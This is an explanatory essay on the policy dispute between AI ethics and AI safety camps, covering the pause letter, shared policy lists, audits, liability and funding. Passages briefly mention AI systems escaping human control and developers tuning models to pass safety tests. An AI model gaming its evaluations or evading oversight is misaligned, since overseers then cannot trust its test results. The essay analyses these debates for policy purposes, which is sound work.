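# Do win-win framings hide priority conflicts between AI harm agendas?

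## The two agendas and the idea of a shared policy list

The present-harm agenda and the catastrophic-risk agenda are two sets of priorities in the debate over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of the present-harm agenda want governments to deal first with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers. Supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda want governments to focus first on preventing disasters that have not happened yet: AI-assisted attacks that cause mass casualties, a loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. Several authors have published lists of policies that they say serve both agendas. Critics on each side reply that the lists pass over the harder question of what to do when supporters of both agendas want the same committee seat, the same clause in a law or the same money.

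The arrest of Angela Lipps illustrates the present-harm agenda. In July 2025 police arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman from Tennessee, over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News (2026) described the account in her lawsuit in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*. A police investigator ran facial recognition software on a fake identity card that the real suspect had carried, and the software returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. A detective in Fargo then requested an arrest warrant without, the suit alleges, investigating properly. Lipps was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her attorney produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car. The software doesn't account for all of her time in jail because, according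 to the suit, she spent part of it in Tennessee while the authorities resolved alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Police have acknowledged investigative errors, as Lacsina reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

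Supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda have no such record of past cases and work from scenarios. In a common one, a person with no training in virology uses an AI system to design or make a dangerous pathogen and sets off an epidemic. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists such misuse as a core risk, along with war between great powers and loss of control, in which AI systems disempower humanity while pursuing goals that people do not share. The paper treats loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon. Many supporters of the present-harm agenda think loss of control is too unlikely to plan for.

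### Disputed labels

The present-harm agenda is usually called "AI ethics" and the catastrophic-risk agenda "AI safety", though some writers call them "near-term" and "long-term". According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both took shape as distinct research fields from the mid-2010s. Safety research began largely with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ethics research grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum once systems in everyday use began to do visible harm.

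In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to all four names. They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the word can belittle people who care about these problems by implying that they are short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters the other side and is probably wrong as well, since AI that people cannot control may do serious damage within a decade. "Ethics" is misleading because concern for distant generations is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Safety", if it means only protection from extinction, implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it affects.

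Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) had earlier criticized the labels based on time. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* broke them into four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the others. For example, an unfair algorithm in use today might have the long-term effect of entrenching inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought that the labels led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for example, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Two other researchers pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument had never assumed they were close.

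Forecasts have since shortened enough to make "long-term" an odd term. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, proposed dropping it in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He noted that experts who in 2020 spoke of decades until the critical breakthrough now often spoke of single-digit years.

The labels "present-harm" and "catastrophic-risk" describe what a person wants done first, but many people fit neither. Bristow and colleagues treat the two camps as stereotypes and list open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians, people outside the rich countries, and accelerationists, who want faster AI development, as groups that belong to neither. A person's view on whether AI companies hold too much power also doesn't reliably predict their view on whether recent AI progress was a real step change, or on whether it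 is dangerous to release powerful models for anyone to download.

Survey evidence gives them some support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most frequent choice. Concentration of power followed at 23.5%, disinformation at 22.1% and dangerous capabilities in AI systems at 21.6%. These panel totals do not show how many individuals mixed the two agendas, but two blocs with agreed top threes would have produced much higher figures. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment within five years at 11%, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly, for example as more than a million deaths or losses above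 $100 billion. Under such a definition, inequality and unemployment, a standard topic of the present-harm agenda, is also a catastrophic risk.

The division is still real. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to a factual disagreement about whether uncontrollable AI is a serious or a negligible prospect. They also see a difference in values, between protecting the most people, including future generations, and attending to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The research literature is more sharply divided than the people are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to sort 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field in any depth. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that links ran mostly within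 each field and that those between the two were fragile. This lack of engagement is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on statistical outliers has little reason to discuss welfare algorithms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted just 32 papers that confronted the other field directly, but they define the divide itself as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding.

### The pause letter of March 2023

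That struggle reached a wide public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 and signed by more than 31,000 people. The institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and also of "loss of control of our civilization". Its less famous policy list called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, independent audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

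Four researchers answered the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They had written a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, which the letter had cited in support. They agreed with several of the recommendations and said that they had themselves proposed watermarking two years earlier, but they rejected the letter's emphasis. The letter, they wrote, "addresses none of the ongoing harms from these systems", among which they counted the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they wanted gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders to have a say.

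"None" was too strong, given that the letter did bring up propaganda and liability. On data and on the treatment of workers the criticism was fair, because the letter was silent about both. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, put the objection more exactly when she spoke to Reuters for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: the letter "asserts a set of priorities", she said, and one that suited the institute's supporters. The foundation of Elon Musk, who had signed, was a major donor. Mitchell's complaint would stand even if she approved of every item on the policy list. (Bender, for her part, later rejected the word "schism" for the whole quarrel.)

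The signatories did not all agree with each other either. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories in person. Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Several worried about misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, which were part of Gebru and colleagues' case against the letter. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot establish what the typical signatory thought, but it does show that people can sign the same text for largely unrelated reasons.

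### What a synergy mapping leaves open

In the spring of 2023, people on both sides wanted watermarking but still fought over the letter that proposed it. Some people responded by listing the points of agreement. By October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, had written a joint letter proposing three policies that were meant to address both current and future harms. Other authors have published longer lists.

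A synergy mapping is a list or table that sorts policies by their effect on the two agendas. A policy is *synergistic* if it helps both, *conflicting* if it helps one and hurts the other, and *independent* if it affects only one. Watermarking is probably synergistic. A right to appeal an automated loan decision looks independent, because it does little about pandemics or runaway AI. A rule that allowed only a few licensed companies to hold the most powerful models might be conflicting, because it could make misuse harder while adding to the concentration of power that Gebru and colleagues count as a harm.

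These classes give the direction of a policy's effects, but not their size or the policy's price. Suppose that three measures, A, B and C, each reduce both present and catastrophic harm, measured on a common scale of points, and that the budget covers only one of them. All three are synergistic, so the mapping cannot distinguish between them, and whoever holds the budget has to decide how much each kind of harm should count. If present harm has weight *w* and catastrophic harm has weight 1 − *w*, a measure that removes *p* points of present harm and *c* points of catastrophic harm scores *wp* + (1 − *w*)*c*.

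| Measure | Present harm removed | Catastrophic harm removed | Score with 3/4 on present harm | Score with equal weights | Score with 3/4 on catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Reversing the weights reverses the ranking. If *w* is the weight on present harm, A scores 1 + 4*w*, B scores 3 and C scores 5 − 4*w*, so A wins when present harm gets more than half the weight and C wins when it gets less. A mediator might choose B, but B never ranks first alone and at best ties with A and C when the weights are equal. A budget that funds two measures can always include B, but the two agendas would still disagree about whether to add A or C.

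People may also disagree about the points. Someone who finds the catastrophic scenarios far-fetched could divide every figure in that column by ten. Each measure would still reduce both harms a little and still be synergistic. But at equal weights, A would score 2.55, B 1.65 and C 0.75. So two people could accept the same mapping, weigh the two kinds of harm equally, and still want to spend the money differently.

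This is a point about logic, not a criticism of any published mapping. An author may list the policies' effect sizes and costs alongside the classes, or may only want to show that a policy for one agenda need not damage the other, for which the classes are enough. The example is also simplified, since real harms are not measured in points and governments rarely have to choose exactly one measure out of three. But nobody can work out which measure to choose just from knowing that A, B and C all help both agendas.

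Supporters of the two agendas compete for more than money to fund their measures. They also disagree about whom governments should appoint as advisers, and about what amount of computing power, damage or death, or what type of harm, should trigger a legal duty. They dispute whether a laboratory's test of a model should count for more than the testimony of someone whom an algorithm has wronged. Once a law is in force, they dispute which violations an agency with a handful of investigators should pursue first.

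## The case for common ground

Authors who want the two agendas to cooperate often begin with what each side could learn from the other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two debates as disconnected. They argued that people concerned with advanced AI should pay attention to the short term, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could greatly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on privacy or algorithmic bias could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning. This exchange is a little lopsided, since it gives long-termists a reason to back privacy laws but gives privacy advocates only a reason to read forecasts.

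A year earlier, Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, went further, claiming that the best opportunities "require no compromise or other sacrifice". If an activity helps with both near-term and long-term AI, people on either side will want it without having to settle whose concern matters more. Baum's examples were a professional norm that AI researchers should care about the social effects of their work, technical research on making any AI system more beneficial, and policy with the same aim. Baum still expected people who care about AI's effects on society to disagree about which effects to focus on, and to have to trade and compromise as people do in ordinary politics.

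### Agreement on policies without agreement on reasons

In 2021, the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a method for finding common ground. They took it from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on a practical outcome among people who disagree about the reasons for it. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) presents this as a strategy that well-functioning legal systems use to cope with deep moral disagreement.

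Sunstein's 1994 lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, include an example that shows how the method works, the protection of endangered species. Suppose one legislator believes people have duties to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third hopes that obscure plants will yield medicines. They set aside the question of why species matter, since they won't settle it, and look for a specific rule that each can accept on their own grounds, such as a ban on building where a rare bird nests. They justify the ban with the narrowest reason that will do, for example that the bird is close to dying out, and turn to a more general principle only if that reason fails to settle the case. A legislator who loses the vote has lost, as Sunstein put it, "a decision, but not the world", and nobody has to renounce a theory.

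Sunstein also described a looser kind of bargain. Legislators who cannot agree on how strict a regulation should be may still agree that it should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and create an agency on that basis. This leaves the rule's content undecided as well as the reasons for it, and people who took no part in the bargain must settle the content later. The benefits Sunstein claimed for incomplete agreements apply mostly to agreements on particular outcomes.

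Even those can produce a ranking that nobody has defended. In another of Sunstein's examples, the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Its members could not agree on which crimes were worst, and they lacked the data to set sentences by deterrent effect, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. This spared them an argument about ranking crimes, but the guidelines still contained a ranking, because some crimes carried longer sentences than others. Sunstein conceded that the commission might have copied past ignorance or prejudice along with past practice. A government that declines to rank the two AI agendas will likewise rank them, in effect, when it writes a budget.

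Stix and Maas thought that AI policy met the two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement: the underlying dispute looked intractable, and some policies were urgent. They sketched four areas where one might work:

- **Publication of risky research.** Some people fear that criminals will use published AI research against vulnerable groups, and others fear the eventual open release of very advanced systems. Both could support more cautious norms for researchers.
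- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together for years on international limits.
- **Disinformation.** A society that cannot tell what is true will handle every kind of risk badly.
- **Covert influence over behaviour.** Rules against it would protect people from surveillance and manipulation now. They could also stop one group or generation from using AI to lock in its values for good.

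They also argued that experts influence policy more when they stand together. Their negative example was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. Their positive examples were the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for recombinant DNA work, and the scientists whose campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems prepared the way for the 1972 treaty on them. Three chosen cases cannot establish much, and Stix and Maas were cautious about how much the nanotechnology quarrel had mattered. The missile scientists also held to concrete policy goals throughout, and supporters of the two AI agendas would first have to find such goals.

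Stix and Maas acknowledged that their proposal had limits. An agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it can break without warning, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. They called it a stopgap, and warned that a hasty agreement on one policy could cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different one. They also admitted that their sense of urgency was a judgement others might reject. But they saw loose wording as the worst danger. Two groups that endorse only "responsible AI development", rather than a certification scheme with named safety tests, have agreed on very little, and they may also have stopped arguing about what the phrase means.

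### The published lists

The best-known lists are more specific than "responsible AI development" but less specific than a scheme with named tests. One is the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which sets out three measures on a single page. The Center is a non-profit that in 2023 published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The document quotes two of the measures from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, a research group that works on the present-harm agenda, and the third from the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft.

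The first measure is legal liability. The AI Now Institute had argued that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to use a standard disclaimer to push all responsibility onto the smaller companies that build on their models. According to the Center for AI Safety, better liability rules could help people get redress for misinformation and algorithmic bias, and would also give companies a reason to prioritize safety from the start.

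The list also calls for regulators to examine a model throughout the product cycle, including its training data and design, not only the finished application. They might then catch data that leads to biased decisions, and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. To reduce catastrophic risk, the Center for AI Safety hoped that scrutiny of training data would help prevent goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards a goal that differs from the one they meant. It also hoped that the extra oversight would slow AI development. Someone who fears losing control of AI might value that delay most, while someone who wants fairer lending decisions may not value it at all.

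Human oversight is the last item on the list. A person with the power to override a system can correct a biased or false output, and can switch off a hazardous system before it does damage. How much this helps depends on how the person uses that power. In the Angela Lipps case, a human detective handled the software's lead before the arrest warrant was issued, and police still arrested her.

Arnold and Toner (2024), two Georgetown University researchers, argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the existential risk and tech ethics camps had a common opponent. They pointed to a manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, in which a venture capitalist listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Dozens of AI bills had meanwhile stalled in Congress. Arnold and Toner thought that the two camps were helping technology lobbyists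 by fighting each other, and they suggested policies that each camp could support for its own reasons.

They wanted governments to pay experts more and hire them faster, because regulators who don't understand AI cannot control any of its risks. An agency with good engineers could question a vendor's claims about a welfare algorithm and judge whether a laboratory had properly tested whether its AI could help with biological weapons. They also asked for more investment in the science of measuring AI systems. At the time, companies could choose the test results that made their products look best, and there were few reproducible ways to compare the dangers of different systems. Independent auditors would then make sure that companies ran the right tests properly.

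Arnold and Toner also proposed a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government funding and investigative powers, like those in aviation. A record of incidents would show officials which harms to act on now. It might also show how more powerful systems could fail, if those systems turn out to be larger versions of today's. Companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety would have to disclose information such as training data, internal test results and how they manage risk. The government should also settle who is liable when AI causes harm, since a company that never pays for damage has little reason to prevent it.

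The case for common ground is strongest on disclosure. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), count transparency rules among the least controversial ways to regulate model developers. They cite two computer scientists who both support disclosure despite disagreeing sharply about the danger. Yoshua Bengio has warned, with colleagues, that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and wants companies to report incidents and register key facts about their most capable systems. Andrew Ng has dismissed the risk of extinction as "sensationalist", yet urged Congress to mandate transparency. It is also fairly easy to satisfy both agendas here, because a law that requires a company to publish its safety tests can also require it to describe its training data.

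Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, extended the argument from particular measures to regulation as a whole. The three law professors saw "little reason to think" that addressing one category of AI risk would impede addressing others. In their view, the hard step is getting AI onto the political agenda, and a political culture that takes one AI risk seriously is more likely to take another seriously. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to cover new dangers instead of starting from scratch. Fear of catastrophe can also bring in money and votes from people who would not otherwise care about discrimination or privacy.

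Tokson and colleagues gave red teaming as an example of a measure with two uses. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. They can check whether it produces toxic text, and also how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. But a team with two weeks to test a model still has to decide how many days to spend on each.

Their wider claim is a political prediction, which they support with reasoning rather than data. Concern about one risk plausibly increases the total attention that AI receives. That would be good for both agendas even if one got most of the increase, so the prediction could come true and supporters of the other agenda could still have a legitimate complaint about their share.

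### Counting votes and ranking risks

Simple arithmetic also supports the political argument for a coalition. Suppose a council has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Thirty members care most about present harms, 30 care most about catastrophic risks, and 40 want neither group's laws. Neither group of 30 can pass a bill alone, but together they have 60 votes and can pass one that contains something for both.

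The two groups have 60 votes together only if no member belongs to both. If ten members do, the groups contain only 50 people and the bill fails. Even a coalition of 60 can lose nine votes and still pass the bill, but not ten. The 40 other members could also offer either group a weaker bill on its favourite subject, and together they would have 70 votes. The threat of such a deal gives each group a reason to treat the other well, but also a reason to worry about being left out.

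This arithmetic gives the groups a reason to vote together even if no single policy helps both agendas. A bill could combine limits on police facial recognition with security rules for laboratories that handle pathogens, and pass because each group votes for the other's half. The members could make this trade openly, without claiming that limits on facial recognition prevent pandemics. A shared list is useful when it identifies a single measure that both groups already want, so that neither has to trade.

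Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, wanted the two sides to compare risks in a common format. They borrowed a chart from corporate risk management, the risk matrix, which plots the likelihood of an event against its impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI that causes human extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias and discrimination have an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. Two principles guide the response. *Proportionality* means the effort spent on a risk should reflect its size, and *alignment* means planners should consider all the risks together so that the responses fit with each other. Planners can tolerate each risk, treat it with precautions, transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or terminate the activity that causes it.

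Sætra and Danaher compared this to a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another worries that the business model has no future. A competent board would work on both. The comparison holds as long as the board roughly agrees on how likely each problem is. If a biased benefits system is certain to harm 10,000 people, and an AI disaster that would harm 100 million has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected number of victims is 10,000 in both cases. If the chance of disaster is one in 100, its expected number of victims rises to a million, and if the chance is one in a million, it falls to 100. The matrix helps people see that they disagree about this one probability, but it cannot be used to estimate it.

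An agreement to "tolerate" a risk could also change little. Sætra and Danaher suggested the two sides might conclude that extinction risks should be "acknowledged but tolerated". Supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda who accepted that wording would gain recognition of those risks but no precautions against them.

Sætra and Danaher admitted that some critics would reject the exercise altogether. Choosing which risks to place on a chart is a political act, and some people regard the phrase "existential risk" as a warning sign. Emily Bender, who co-wrote a response to the pause letter, said that those who use the phrase are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further and linked the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubted that anyone with such views would fill in a risk matrix.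 They saw at most a slim chance of a truce on a few points of overlap, including banning military uses of AI and auditing algorithms.

### What a call for audits leaves undecided

Curl and Rozenshtein's view is more guarded than the one in the lists. They describe seven factors that should shape any AI law, including whether it prevents harm or responds to it, how it affects the concentration of power, and whether anyone can enforce it. They write that these factors are "often in tension" and that there are "few free lunches". For example, encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may spread power more widely but make misuse harder to stop. They also don't think one general "AI" bill will do. News reports described both Colorado's 2024 AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI laws, although the Colorado law addresses biased decisions and the California law addresses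 catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Curl and Rozenshtein's account of liability shows that an item on several of the lists can require different remedies for different agendas. Liability works badly for people who cannot afford a lawyer, for large groups in which each person has lost too little to sue, and for disasters so large that the company responsible could never pay for them. So it is weakest for many of the people the present-harm agenda is meant to protect, and for the events the catastrophic-risk agenda is meant to prevent. Poor claimants need cheaper access to the courts. For disasters, Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance or an industry-wide compensation fund, modelled on the one that American law provides for nuclear accidents. Two legislators who both support "AI liability" may therefore want to spend the next session on different bills.

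Auditing is a better test, because a legislature has now had to write it into law. Arnold and Toner wrote that both camps had called for credible third-party audits. They proposed that federal agencies buy certain AI systems only if an auditor has certified them, and that the government supervise the auditors through a body like the one that oversees public companies' accountants. But the AI Now Institute, on the present-harm side, warned in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that governments and companies were adopting audits rapidly despite unresolved concerns. Sarah Myers West of AI Now said in May 2023 that an emphasis on audits would leave "under-resourced third parties to police the technologies of multibillion-dollar tech giants". AI Now, the source of two of the Center for AI Safety's three proposals, therefore distrusted audits, which were prominent on Arnold and Toner's list.

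In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that made Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, each large developer of frontier models must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

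The auditor checks compliance with the act, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A wrongful arrest like that of Lipps falls far below this threshold, and an auditor could give a developer a perfect report without checking whether its model treats job applicants fairly. Illinois had already passed a separate law on discriminatory AI in hiring. The two laws are a small piece of evidence for Tokson and colleagues' view, because acting on one kind of risk clearly did not prevent the state from acting on the other. But the laws have different purposes, so they are not an example of a single audit serving both.

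A single audit covering both discrimination and catastrophic risk would need different skills and different pass marks for each. An auditor who looks for discrimination must first choose a definition of fairness, and Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21, many of them incompatible with each other. An auditor who looks for catastrophic risk has to decide what counts as "safe enough", which they call extremely difficult, and has to watch for developers who tune their models to pass the test. A law could require both examinations, but it would then need two sets of standards and probably two teams, and someone would have to decide which standards to write first.

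The choice of auditor is a further problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would admit non-profits, accounting and law firms, security testers and government bodies if they are independent and technically competent. But few people know enough to do the work, and many of them own shares in the leading AI companies, so a strict rule against such holdings would leave even fewer candidates. Recruiting more widely would bring in people with other knowledge, such as how employers actually use hiring software, but they may be unable to judge a laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities.

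Who pays the auditor also affects independence. The AI Now Institute distinguishes first-, second- and third-party audits partly because auditors in different positions have different incentives. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit how much an auditor may depend on one client's fees, and notes that firms with other customers could meet that limit more easily. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that audit costs can also strengthen large companies against small ones, although Illinois limits that effect by exempting developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. The state could have removed auditors' dependence on developers by hiring the auditors itself and paying them from the fees its emergency management agency can already charge large developers for administering the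 act.

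## The objection from advocates focused on present harms

Some supporters of the present-harm agenda would distrust a joint agenda even if the state chose and paid every auditor. They argue that a call for unity favours the catastrophic-risk camp because that camp has far more money and easier access to officials, and so would write most of any shared agenda. They also argue that the two camps were never one movement, and that the catastrophic-risk camp's talk of catastrophe would help AI companies. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, so each needs its own evidence.

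### Separate histories

In July 2023, after two journalists asked her about the apparent schism between "AI safety" and "AI ethics", the linguist Emily Bender published an essay called *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. In the passage that OODA Loop reproduced, she objected that "schism" implies a whole that later broke apart, and that no such whole had existed. If she is right, people who decline a call for unity are turning down an offer of alliance, not prolonging a split within one movement. Her remark that those who speak of existential risk are "not natural allies" is consistent with this view.

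Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a longer and harsher history in 2024. They traced the desire of so many organisations to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a very broad range of abilities at or above the human level, to a set of linked beliefs. They named these beliefs the "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The last two matter most in AI policy. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, often by calculating the results. Longtermists think that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

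Bender (2026) recounts in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that Gebru and Torres read the movements' own texts and traced their ideas and overlapping communities back to British and American eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, they argue that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that people in it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If they are right, people who study racist systems would be joining a movement with racist roots if they entered an alliance.

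The best reply is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Learning of a eugenicist past would not help a legislator judge whether an AI system can help someone make a pathogen. Allies also don't need a shared past. Sunstein's three legislators could protect the same bird without having belonged to the same movement. The history also fits some people who warn of extinction better than others. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists who do so, spent decades on machine learning before they took up the subject.

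Present-harm advocates also disagree about the history of the term "safety". Bender treats it as the other camp's label, but Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, claims it for her own side. Nelson told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that early safety work by academics and technology companies had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government tried to narrow the term in 2023. The Blueprint supports part of this account, since its principle of "Safe and Effective Systems" covered discrimination and bias, as Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*.

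### Money and access

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The spending created a pipeline of people into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship that placed a staff member with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI.

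Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher in Washington, described the same pattern in May 2026 on an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). She said effective altruists were putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. In her view, this money gives progressives in Washington a motive to convince themselves that an alliance is a good idea.

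These figures show that one camp is rich, but not how much richer it is, because none of them comes with a matching total for the present-harm camp. They are also small compared with spending on the industry that both camps want to regulate. Bender's encyclopedia article puts global investment in AI at $252.3 billion for 2024 alone, about 750 times the $336 million. Most of that money pays for chips, buildings and staff rather than lobbying, but a company with such resources can afford to outspend either camp in a political fight. Concern about unequal resources is therefore a reason for the camps to join forces as well as a reason to stay apart.

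Access to policymakers is less uneven than funding. In June 2026, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, testified before the Senate Banking Committee, and one of the institute's senior fellows testified before a House subcommittee. In October the institute co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke and the crowd cheered Lina Khan, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement. Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Bender cite the Senate's AI Insight Forums as a place where the existential-risk camp got a hearing, but by their own count only one of the nine forums was devoted entirely to existential risk.

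The catastrophic-risk camp has also had trouble reaching the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, drew a combined 8,000 or so views in 2025 and early 2026. One video that the group paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. Because officials respond to voters as well as donors, the present-harm camp may have more to offer them than its budget suggests.

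### Whose terms

Unequal strength would affect a joint agenda even if everyone negotiated in good faith. Suppose the two camps could win 10 points of policy together, while alone the catastrophic-risk camp could win 4 and the present-harm camp 1. If a point is worth the same to both, then under John Nash's standard bargaining model each side gets what it could win alone plus half the gain from cooperating. The gain here is 10 − (4 + 1) = 5, so the catastrophic-risk camp gets 6.5 points and the present-harm camp 3.5.

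The present-harm camp gets only about a third of the joint agenda, as its advocates fear, but that is three and a half times what it would have got alone. Refusing makes sense if the alliance would set the camp back by more than 2.5 points in some other way, for example if endorsing the other camp's warnings would damage its reputation. Waiting might also be better than joining now. If independent organising raised what the present-harm camp could win alone from 1 point to 3, the two camps' combined gain from cooperating would fall to 3 points, but the present-harm camp's share of a later deal would rise to 4.5.

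A weaker camp can lose the dispute over wording even when policymakers mention the harms it focuses on. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded the mention of current harms, but Chen objected that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI".

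Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had explained in *Science* that July what such a heading could leave out. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI within the larger social systems that use it. For example, engineers might train a model to refuse every request for help with a weapon, but a welfare office could still use it to cut off people who qualify for benefits. Testing the model alone would miss this problem, which depends on how the office uses the model and whether anyone can appeal. A joint agenda that defines safety as a property of models would barely address it.

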